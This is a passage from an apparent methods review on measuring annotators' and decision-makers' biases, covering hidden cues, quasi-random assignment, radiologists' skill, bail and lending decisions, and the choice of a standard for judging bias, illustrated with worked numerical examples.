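| Per-annotator model | A weight or rule for each feature | None |

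Suppose a teacher's error table shows that she passes 30% of bad essays. She may pass 30% of bad essays of every length, or 50% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones, and the table would be the same. A per-annotator model can distinguish these cases because it relates her labels to length. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010) took a step toward this in *Modeling annotator expertise* by letting annotators' expertise vary with the data they see.

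An analyst can also combine the two approaches by giving the teacher's model one more feature, the share of other teachers who passed the same essay. The weight on length then shows whether she rewards length more than her colleagues do, comparing essays that they passed at the same rate. With only three colleagues per essay, that share is a rough measure of quality, so the weight on length will still include some of the effect of quality. If all the teachers overvalue length equally, the weight will be close to zero.

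A joint model has the same blind spot, since it can record a shared bias as difficulty. Suppose annotators make more mistakes on comments written in a dialect. The dialect may be hard for them to follow, or they may lean towards calling it toxic. Gold-standard labels can separate these explanations if they include both toxic and harmless comments:

| Comments | Toxic ones labelled toxic | Harmless ones labelled toxic |
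|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dialect, if it is harder to judge | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Dialect, if annotators lean towards "toxic" | 0.92 | 0.23 |

The second row represents difficulty by halving the log-odds in the first row, and the third represents a bias toward flagging by adding 1 to them. In both the second and third rows, annotators wrongly flag about a quarter of harmless dialect comments. But difficulty makes them miss more of the toxic comments, while bias makes them miss fewer. In practice both may be present, so the analyst should look at the rates of wrongly flagged and missed comments together.

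### Evidence from four annotators

When Chew and colleagues judged their sentence-pair labels by each annotator's own later view instead of the consensus, the standard deviation between items fell from 0.74 to 0.05 and the standard deviation between annotators rose from 0.30 to 1.19. In their consensus-based analysis, they also report a standard deviation of 0.22 between two "trials", which they interpret as variation within a person. But the trials are two ways of scoring the same labels, so the figure doesn't measure how much people's labels change from one occasion to another. One trial counts any departure from the consensus as an error. The other also considers whether the annotator later thought that the explanation for the label made sense.

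The odds of a departure from the consensus were nine times as high for pairs where annotators accepted more than one label as valid. This is partly built into the measure, because accepting several labels is a kind of disagreement. But annotators had lower odds of later rejecting their own labels on these pairs (odds ratio 0.68). People may find their own reading of an ambiguous pair coherent even when others read it differently. Surface features such as sentence length and word overlap predicted departures from the consensus poorly, so a per-annotator model with only those features would miss most of the difficulty.

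The spread of 1.19 may reflect strictness in reviewing labels more than skill in giving them. When Chew and colleagues modelled everyone's reviews of everyone's labels, the standard deviation was 1.08 between reviewers and only 0.13 between labellers. Someone who rejects few of their own labels may simply be a lenient reviewer. Particular combinations of labeller and reviewer added a standard deviation of 0.48, which Chew and colleagues see as a sign that some people interpret the sentences alike. However, in four of the 16 combinations people reviewed their own labels, so a preference for one's own work could explain part of this variation.

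With 500 items, we can draw conclusions about how items differ when the consensus is the truth. We can also describe these four annotators, but four are too few to show how much annotators in general differ. Even if we knew each person's error rate exactly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among the four would be compatible with a population standard deviation of about 0.7 to 4.4, assuming a normal distribution. For a standard deviation of 0.30, the range is about 0.2 to 1.1, so the two ranges overlap.

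The estimate of 0.05 between items is also uncertain. The typical annotator rejected only about 7% of their own labels, and each item had about four labels, so most items had no rejections. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty and annotators' tendencies can be confounded when there are few annotators or few repeated labels, and they recommend designs with more of both.

### Adding some of a person's examples to the training data

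An older experiment separated difficulty from personal style without having annotators work on the same cases. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied datasets in which crowd workers had written the examples. The researchers trained BERT on everyone's examples except one worker's, then tested it on that worker's. For the most productive writers in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy ranged from 13.5 points lower to 8.2 points higher than on a random test set of the same size.

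Low accuracy on a new writer's examples could mean that the examples are hard or that the model has not seen the writer's style. Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the writer's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep the training set the same size. If the examples were inherently hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs.

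The increases are good evidence that the model had needed to learn something about each writer. Some of what it learned may not have been style, since examples from someone who writes mostly about chemistry also teach the model some chemistry. The MNLI result is harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues attribute the differences between its writers mostly to difficulty, but accuracy on a new writer was never more than 3 points below accuracy on the random test set, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. MNLI also had over 400,000 examples from 380 writers, so the model may already have seen most styles.

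The same test could work for people who only label cases. The analyst trains a model on other annotators' labels and checks how well it predicts one person's labels, then adds some of that person's labels to the training data, marked as theirs. If the model then predicts the person's remaining labels more accurately, the person has tendencies that the model could not learn from the others' labels. If it doesn't, the remaining errors may come from hard cases, from the person's own inconsistency, or from a tendency that the model needs more labels to learn.

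## Information the model does not see and cases that are not assigned at random

A clinician can see that a patient is pale, confused or short of breath, but a model of the clinician's decisions usually has only the chart. A *hidden cue* is anything that influences an annotator's labels but is missing from the model's features. A hidden cue that is equally common in every group mostly makes the labels harder to predict, but one that is more common in one group can make a fair annotator look biased.

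Experts often make good use of information the model lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not improve it on average. A model of a radiologist that is given only the images will probably miss part of what the radiologist responds to.

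### How a hidden cue changes the weight on a group

Suppose a clinician rates how urgently patients need care, and the ratings follow

rating = b₀ + β × group + γ × cue + (weighted sum of the recorded features)

where *group* is 1 for patients in group B and 0 for those in group A, and *cue* is 1 for patients who look unwell. The chart doesn't record how patients look, so the analyst has to leave the cue out. The regression weight on group membership is then, on average,

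apparent effect = true effect + γδ

β is the true effect, and δ is how much more common the cue is in group B than in group A among patients with the same recorded features. The extra term appears because group membership partly predicts the cue, so the weight on group membership absorbs part of the cue's effect.

Suppose the clinician ignores group membership, so the true group effect is 0, but adds 2.0 points for patients who look unwell. If the share of patients who look unwell is 15 percentage points higher in group B, the model will have a group effect of 0 + 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30. Adding more charts narrows the confidence interval around 0.30 but does not correct the error.

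The same term can hide a real bias. If the clinician rates patients in group B 0.30 points lower than equally ill patients in group A, the apparent effect is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0.

A recorded feature can also hide a real effect by acting as a proxy for the group. Suppose the clinician rates group B 0.30 points lower and the two groups are the same size, but the analyst includes patients' home district in the model instead of their group. If 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the south of the city, the weight on living in the south will be −0.24, and the clinician will seem to rate patients by where they live. The model's average predictions for the two groups will differ by only 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.19 points.

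The best remedy is to measure the cue for a sample of cases. A nurse could record whether each of the next 400 patients looks unwell. With 200 patients in each group, the simple difference in the cue's frequency between groups would have a standard error of at most 0.05. If that isn't possible, the analyst can calculate how strong a hidden cue would have to be to explain the result. An apparent effect of 0.30 disappears if γδ is 0.30. This is plausible for a cue worth 2.0 points but impossible for one worth 0.2 points, because δ would have to be 1.5 and it cannot exceed 1.

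The formula is only approximate for logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. In that case, leaving out an influential cue tends to pull the weight on the group toward zero, even if the cue is equally common in both groups.

### Testing whether an expert uses unrecorded information

An analyst who knows how each case turned out can test for one kind of hidden cue. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, ask whether an expert's decisions are related to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. If they are, the expert probably knows something useful that the features leave out. The test works as follows:

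1. Match the cases into pairs with identical or nearly identical features.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, swap the expert's two decisions with probability one half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions with no more errors than the expert made.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals' emergency departments. Physicians had decided whether to hospitalise each patient. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. The table compares the physicians with two simple rules based on the score.

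| Decision rule | Patients hospitalised | Correct decisions | Patients with adverse outcomes hospitalised | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were less accurate overall than either rule, but they passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. The swap made no difference in the other 956, usually because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or the patients had the same outcome. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine features, a swap would be equally likely to add or remove errors in each of the 44 informative pairs, and a split as lopsided as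 42 to 2 would almost never occur (p < 0.001).

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about individual physicians. The test pools data from three hospitals. If one hospital admits patients more readily and its patients are sicker than those with the same nine values elsewhere, the test can give a positive result even if no physician recognises the sicker patients. The decision to admit may also affect the outcome, since only a hospitalised patient can have an urgent procedure right away. Alur and colleagues argue that this effect is limited here because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure.

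Running the test on one physician's patients would avoid comparing hospitals, but it would need a lot of data. Only about 4% of the 1,000 pairs were informative. At that rate, a physician with 200 patients would provide about four informative pairs, and all four would favour the physician by chance one time in 16. Close matches are also rare when there are many features. In that situation, Alur and colleagues suggest checking whether adding the expert's decision to a model of the outcome improves its predictions on unseen cases.

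For a per-annotator model, a positive result means that some of the mismatches between the model and the annotator come from information the annotator has and the model lacks, rather than from noise. No model with the same features can fully reproduce that annotator's decisions, however much data the analyst collects. The result is also a reason to doubt the weights, because the unrecorded information may be more common in one group. But it doesn't show that any particular weight is wrong, since δ could still be zero.

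A negative result does not rule out hidden cues, because the test detects only those that help to predict the outcome. Suppose a reviewer marks down applicants with a certain accent. If the accent is unrelated to ability, the test would miss this cue, even though it could distort the weight on any group in which the accent is common.

### Annotators who receive different cases

Hidden cues can also distort comparisons between annotators. Suppose a specialist and a general physician would each call 80% of severe cases urgent and 20% of mild ones. Colleagues refer their worst cases to the specialist, so two-thirds of the specialist's cases are severe, compared with one-sixth of the general physician's. The specialist therefore calls 60% of cases urgent and the general physician 30%. If the chart doesn't record severity, the specialist's model will give the same chart a higher probability of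 "urgent" than the general physician's model will. Models that estimate how harsh each examiner is have the same problem when examiners share no cases.

Referrals can create an apparent bias against a group. If a clinic sends all its male patients to the specialist but only the sickest of its female patients, the specialist will seem to rate women as more urgent than men with the same charts.

Random assignment prevents both problems, because every annotator then receives a similar mix of cases and hidden cues. Courts and hospitals rarely assign cases by lottery, but the annotator is often whoever is on duty. Economists call this *quasi-random assignment*. An analyst can partly check it by testing whether the recorded features of cases predict who receives them. Where rotas differ by hospital or time of day, annotators should be compared within the same hospital and shift.

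Random assignment does not make hidden cues equally common in groups A and B. For annotator j, the apparent group effect is still

(true effect)ⱼ + γⱼδ

where random assignment gives every annotator the same δ. Subtracting one annotator's apparent effect from another's therefore cancels the hidden cue only if both annotators respond to it equally. If δ is 0.15 and one clinician adds 2.0 points for patients who look unwell while another adds 1.0, their apparent group effects differ by 0.15 even if neither cares about group membership.

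### Skill and thresholds among radiologists

Quasi-random assignment lets an analyst separate two reasons why annotators give different numbers of positive labels. One annotator may have a lower threshold, or may be worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, an earlier economic study of doctors, separated differences between patients from differences in doctors' general tendency to order scans. But that study assumed that all doctors rank patients the same way, as Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) point out in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*.

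Chan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their own study, which a journal published in 2022. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. For each radiologist they calculated two rates:

- The *diagnosis rate* is the share of all the radiologist's patients who received a diagnosis of pneumonia.
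- The *miss rate* is the share of all the radiologist's patients who went home without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

The researchers could not count false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. But if radiologists receive similar patients, the two rates can be enough to compare them. Suppose radiologist A diagnoses 12% of patients and misses 2%, while radiologist B diagnoses 9% and misses 1%. Let s be the share of patients who have pneumonia, which is the same for both. Then

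correct diagnoses = s − miss rate

false alarms = diagnosis rate − correct diagnoses = diagnosis rate + miss rate − s

False alarms make up 14% − s of A's patients and 10% − s of B's. A therefore has 4 percentage points more false alarms than B, as well as more misses, whatever the value of s. A different threshold cannot explain both differences, because lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so A must be less skilled.

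The rule can also identify a less skilled radiologist who diagnoses fewer patients. Someone who diagnoses 8% and misses 3% has more misses than B and also more false alarms, because 8 + 3 is more than 9 + 1. But if a radiologist diagnoses 12% and misses 0.5%, we cannot tell from the rates alone whether that person is more skilled than B or just has a lower threshold.

In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by 0.7 percentage points.

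Chan and colleagues then fitted a more detailed model to estimate how much skill matters. In this model, each radiologist receives an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses every patient whose signal is above a threshold. The signal's correlation with the true condition ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

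The model may also explain why less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, it makes sense to diagnose anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13%. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have a 60% chance of pneumonia and 80 have a 5% chance. A radiologist who can tell the two groups apart will diagnose 20 patients, while one who can't will give everyone the average probability of 16% and diagnose all 100.

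A per-annotator model would represent the second radiologist as far more willing to diagnose, although the two radiologists agree on how bad a missed diagnosis is. Telling the second radiologist to diagnose fewer patients could do harm, while better training would help. An auditor cannot tell from the model's offset alone which to recommend.

These conclusions depend on radiologists receiving similar patients. In the full data, Chan and colleagues found small differences between the patients of radiologists with high and low diagnosis rates, so they repeated the analysis at a subset of hospitals where the differences were negligible. The main results held. The rule still can't be used to calculate the gap in true-positive rate between groups of patients. The true-positive rate is 1 − (miss rate)/s, so the analyst would need to know s for each group.

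### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

In the X-ray data, the decision determined whether anyone could learn the truth, and the same is true of bail decisions. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have failed to appear in court. A risk model trained on released defendants may be wrong about detained ones, because the judge may have detained them for reasons that aren't in the records.

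Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this with about 758,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear, then used differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The analyst can use the model to choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for hypothetical detention. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judge released them, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80.

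By this comparison, the model could have matched the strictest judges' reduction in failures to appear while detaining only about half as many additional people. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a broader simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation is less reliable than the direct comparison because it relies on assumed outcomes for some people whom judges detained.

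Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions. Releasing defendants according to its predictions gave better results than the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg's models had outperformed the clinicians. The influences on the judges beyond the recorded features therefore made their decisions worse overall. But a model fitted to several judges also averages out their differences, so some of the improvement may come from that averaging rather than from removing each judge's inconsistency. As with the emergency physicians, a judge can make less accurate decisions than a model and still know something useful.

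Judges seem to differ a lot in how well they use information the model does not see. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm would will see more misconduct, so a fair comparison has to hold the release rate fixed. On that basis, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information. Treating every departure from a model as noise would therefore be roughly right for most of these judges but wrong for the 10% who did better than the algorithm.

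### Prediction mistakes when judges have private information

Almost any single decision by a judge can look reasonable if the judge may have private information and their own views about the downsides of detention. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out the conditions under which an analyst can still show that a judge makes systematic mistakes.

If a judge releases everyone below some level of risk, detains everyone above it, and estimates risk accurately, no group of released defendants should have a higher rate of misconduct than a group of detained defendants would have had if released. This holds even if the judge uses private information to estimate risk. The analyst therefore looks for groups that break this rule.

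Suppose 40% of the young defendants a judge releases fail to appear. Of every 100 older defendants, the same judge releases 60, six of whom fail to appear, and detains 40. Nobody knows how many of those 40 would have failed to appear, but a more lenient judge with similar cases releases 95 of every 100 older defendants, and 11 of them fail to appear. If all 100 were released, at most 16 would fail to appear, those 11 plus the five this judge detains. Six of the 16 are already among the defendants the first judge releases, so at most ten of the 40 that judge detains, or 25%, would have failed to appear.

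The judge released young defendants with an average risk of 40% and detained older ones with an average risk of at most 25%. If the judge's predictions are accurate, no single threshold can produce this pattern, whatever other information the judge had.

The argument requires quasi-random assignment, which justifies using the lenient judge's cases. It also assumes that age may affect the judge's estimate of risk, but not how much the judge minds detaining someone or having them fail to appear. A judge who thinks detention is especially harmful to young people could have a higher threshold for detaining them and produce the same numbers without making any mistake. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges in the city are supposed to decide on the basis of predicted failure to appear, which gives the assumption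 some support there, although the law cannot guarantee that judges have no other preferences.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes that the available bounds are too wide to reveal. The Jerusalem Post reported that the average judge makes such mistakes on 24% of defendants when the analysis accounts for race and whether the charge was a felony.

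The approach can be used to check a suspicious weight in a per-annotator model, such as a large weight on age in a judge's model. If the young defendants the judge released miss court more often than the detained older ones could have, the judge is misjudging how age relates to risk or has different preferences for different ages. If they don't, the judge may be making good use of information the model does not see, and the weight alone is not evidence of a mistake.

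### Preference and belief in lending decisions

An annotator can treat two groups differently because they dislike one group or like the other (*preference-based bias*), or because they expect members of one group to perform worse (*belief-based bias*). Information about how people actually perform can correct a belief-based bias but not a preference-based one.

In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two at an Asian company that makes loans of about $450. Its employees evaluated 311,200 applications from 139,454 people between January 2015 and September 2017 and approved about 44%. Many people applied more than once, so evaluators could see how those applicants had handled earlier loans.

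In Hu and colleagues' model, an evaluator starts with a belief Q about each applicant's credit quality, based on sex, income, education and similar details. The evaluator turns this into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e⁻Q), and values an approval at

z × (p × profit if repaid − (1 − p) × loss if not) − c + random variation

where z is the weight on money and c is the preference-based bias, with c = 0 for women. The belief-based bias is the difference between the starting values of Q for men and women who are otherwise alike. After each loan, the evaluator updates Q using the applicant's repayment record, while c stays the same. If the gap between men and women shrinks as evaluators learn about individuals, the model attributes the part that disappears to belief and the part that persists to preference.

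Both biases favoured women. Men's starting value of Q was 0.104 lower than women's, and c for men was 0.239. Since z was 0.0154, evaluators acted as if approving a man cost 0.239/0.0154, or about 15.5 units of profit.

For one month the company approved every applicant, so Hu and colleagues knew who repaid, even among people the evaluators would normally have rejected. They used that month's data to calculate the true-positive-rate gap their model predicts with and without each bias. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with positive values favouring women.

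| Bias in the model | All applicants | New applicants | Returning applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and belief | 9.69 | 12.31 | 5.13 |
| Belief only | 6.94 | 8.62 | 3.85 |
| Preference only | 5.14 | 5.51 | 4.10 |
| Neither | 2.48 | 2.04 | 2.70 |

Removing the belief-based bias narrowed the gap more for new applicants, and removing the preference narrowed it more for returning ones, as expected if evaluators learn from repayment records. Removing both raised the company's expected profit by 6% but left part of the gap, because men and women also differed in other features the evaluators used.

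Separating preference from mistaken belief depends on several assumptions that the lending records cannot confirm, including that evaluators revise their beliefs in the way the model specifies. In the estimates, a single repaid loan almost completely replaces the starting belief, which keeps a weight of only 0.0002. The model therefore counts nearly any remaining difference between men and women with similar repayment records as preference. An evaluator who kept believing that men with good records had just been lucky would seem to have a preference, even though the cause was a mistaken belief.

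The model also assumes that the recorded features and repayment signals cover everything evaluators know about credit quality, and that a given signal means the same for men and women. If evaluators noticed something else that was more common among women and predicted repayment, its effect would appear in the estimates as bias, as a hidden cue's does in a linear model. Returning applicants are also a selected group, because the company does not lend again to people who have defaulted. If men had to meet a higher standard to get their first loan, the men who return may be unusually reliable in ways the records don't capture.

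The belief-based bias in this model can reflect an accurate belief. Women did repay more reliably, so the evaluators were right about the direction of the difference, but the increase in profit when the model ignores sex suggests that they exaggerated its size. An analyst could test for exaggeration more directly by comparing the 0.104 with the actual difference in repayment between otherwise similar men and women in the month when everyone got a loan.

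Hu and colleagues fitted one model to all the evaluators together, so we cannot tell from the estimates whether a particular evaluator has a preference, a belief or neither. The company assigned applications to evaluators at random, so individual evaluators could be compared fairly. But each would need enough new and returning applicants of both sexes, and for anyone who had seen few people return, it would be hard to separate c from the starting belief.

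## Choosing the standard against which bias is measured

The schoolteacher's marks can show that she favours long essays, but not whether she means to. She may want to mark the argument alone and be misled by length, or she may think that length deserves credit and apply that view accurately. Her marks would be the same in both cases.

### Why behaviour does not reveal a person's aim

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this point while studying AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. They model a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function scores actions by how well they serve the person's aims. The planner turns those aims into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer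 both.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem is not a lack of data. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any aim is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the aim and produce that behaviour anyway.
2. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner.
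3. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
4. Some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the behaviour.
5. A sensible explanation is probably more complicated, because it must also specify how large each of the person's biases is.

For the teacher, three absurd explanations would be:

| Her aim | How she pursues it |
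|---|---|
| None | She gives these marks whatever she wants |
| To give exactly the marks she gives | She succeeds every time |
| To avoid giving the marks she gives | She fails every time |

A preference for simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation of a person's behavior from one in which the person wants the opposite and is mistaken about everything, because the two explanations have almost the same length when written as programs.

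The fifth step is a conjecture, and the steps about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. But an auditor faces the problem even without these steps, because the teacher's two plausible aims fit her marks equally well.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This looks like a bias because we assume those digits have no bearing on a product's worth. People are less likely to agree about whether length matters in an essay.

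Watching someone in new situations helps only if we make such assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his cards are better. We could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that she wants the same thing both times.

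### Three possible standards

An auditor can supply the missing assumption by choosing a standard. The usual standards are the panel's consensus, trusted answers from experts, and the labels that the annotator would stand by after reviewing them.

Suppose the weight on length is 0.3 in teacher A's model and 0 in teacher B's. To measure a teacher's bias relative to a standard, the analyst fits the same kind of model to that standard and subtracts its weight on length from the teacher's.

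| Standard | Its weight on length | Bias of A | Bias of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average marks of all the teachers | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Senior examiners' marks | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each teacher's own marks after review | 0.1 for both | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Teacher A is unbiased by the panel's standard and B by the examiners' standard. By their own standards, A gives length too much weight and B too little. The choice of standard also mattered for Chew and colleagues' four annotators, who differed far more when the researchers used each person's later view instead of the consensus.

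**The panel's consensus** is cheap and needs no outside authority. It suits questions about what people in general think, such as whether most users of a website would find a comment rude. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can share a mistake. They interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed projects aimed for high agreement, partly because they thought outsiders would not accept their labels without it, although several said agreement does not imply correctness.

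**Trusted expert answers** can expose a mistake that the whole panel makes, and they suit questions that have a factual answer. But the trusted answer may measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that recorded outcomes are often *proxies*, such as the cost of a patient's care standing in for medical need. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but hospitals spend 20% less on group B. A doctor who correctly rates both groups as equally in need will seem to favour group B if the analyst uses cost as the standard.

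Experts can also be a poor standard. According to *The Consensus Trap*, academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities will understand a simplified text. The intended readers are a better standard for whether such a text is easy enough.

Measuring bias against **the annotator's own considered view** separates habits that the person would disown from real disagreements with other people. This is useful for feedback, because a teacher who sees that she departs from her own principles has a reason to change. But considered views are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed what people said about their values, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

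An annotator may also endorse a prejudice after careful thought. A recruiter who sincerely believes that women make worse engineers could count as unbiased by this standard while rejecting qualified women. The standard is therefore a poor choice for auditing decisions about other people.

Labels do not always express the annotator's own view. *The Consensus Trap* describes crowd workers who suppress their opinions and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. A model trained on such a worker's labels learns to predict what the worker thinks the client wants. To find out what the worker thinks, the analyst would have to ask in a setting where the answer does not affect pay.

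### One right answer or several

*Perspectivism* is the view that disagreement between annotators can be information worth keeping. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak form, which considers several perspectives only during labelling, from a strong form, which also keeps them in the model's output. Based on a review of 346 papers, *The Consensus Trap* argues that statistical methods that treat annotators as noisy sensors wrongly count differences in perspective as error.

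Perspectivists are right that a stable minority view can be reasonable, but disagreement alone doesn't show that an annotator holds one. Crowd workers often disagree with their own earlier labels, so the analyst first needs to check that a person's view is stable. Even a stable view may be a prejudice or a misunderstanding.

How much weight perspectivism deserves depends on the task. When raters choose which of two AI answers they prefer, their own taste is the natural standard, and an attentive rater who disagrees with the majority isn't wrong. When annotators decide whether a blood cell is cancerous, there is a correct answer, and disagreement mostly shows that the image is hard to judge. When a company asks raters to apply its written policy, a rater who ignores the policy because they dislike it has made a mistake, even if their own view is defensible.

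Many tasks include both items with a single right answer and items on which people can reasonably disagree. Khurana and colleagues give examples from hate speech. Annotators should agree about an open call to exclude a group from society. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. A comment with a reclaimed slur may be impossible to judge without knowing who wrote it, so annotators need more context. An auditor could therefore use a single right answer for comments like the open call to exclusion and report only differences between annotators for comments like the one about boomers.

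Tasks with one true answer are not always easy to tell apart from other tasks. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls the boundary poorly defined and notes that annotators disagree even about medical diagnoses and parts of speech. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought that their cases were truly ambiguous but needed a single label anyway. A moderation system, for instance, has to remove a comment or leave it up.

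Harvey and colleagues also separate five reasons why a label may depart from the standard:

- The annotator did not follow the instructions.
- The instructions were unclear.
- The case did not contain enough information.
- The answer depends on personal values or beliefs.
- The annotator was the wrong kind of annotator for the task, such as an AI model asked for human preferences.

Retraining the annotator makes sense only for the first of these. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as annotator error and refused to pay many of the workers, although unclear instructions or uninformative cases were more likely causes.

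### When the whole panel shares a bias

Let s be a bias that every member of a panel shares, dⱼ the amount by which annotator j differs from the panel's average, and g the bias in the trusted answers. Then

difference from the panel's average = dⱼ

difference from the trusted answers = s + dⱼ − g

The shared bias s cancels out of the first line, and trusted answers reveal only the part of it that the experts do not share. If all the teachers give length 0.3 too much weight, comparing them with examiners who have no such bias would reveal the full 0.3. The comparison would reveal only 0.1 if the examiners overvalued length by 0.2, and nothing if they overvalued it by 0.3. In the last case, a teacher who correctly ignored length would seem to undervalue it by 0.3.

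Annotators can share a bias because they work under the same conditions. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed *blast* cells, which are cancerous. In blocks where 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

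Voting amplifies any error that most people make. If seven people each miss 60% of blasts, independently and at the same rate on every image, their majority vote will miss 71%.

The researchers could detect this bias because specialists had supplied the true answers. But radiologists and airport baggage screeners also tend to miss rare targets, so experts who labelled the same stream of mostly harmless cells might develop the same bias. An organisation can reduce this risk by having its experts judge a set with more positive cases, or by using later test results as the standard.

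### The same labels under two expert standards

Two sets of trusted answers can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant, 28 days apart.

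The researchers scored the labels against those in a public repository and those from a new panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists. The repository listed 25 knees as healthy and 25 as diseased. The panel put 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. It also moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none from diseased to healthy.

The table shows how much the assistant multiplied the odds of a correct label.

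| Standard | Images | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 |
| Repository | 27 clear ones | 1.14 |
| Panel | 27 clear ones | 1.16 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 |

Only the first result is statistically significant in the main analysis. The choice of standard made almost no difference on the 27 clear images. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful knees, where the assistant steered students toward the repository's labels, which came from the same source as its training labels.

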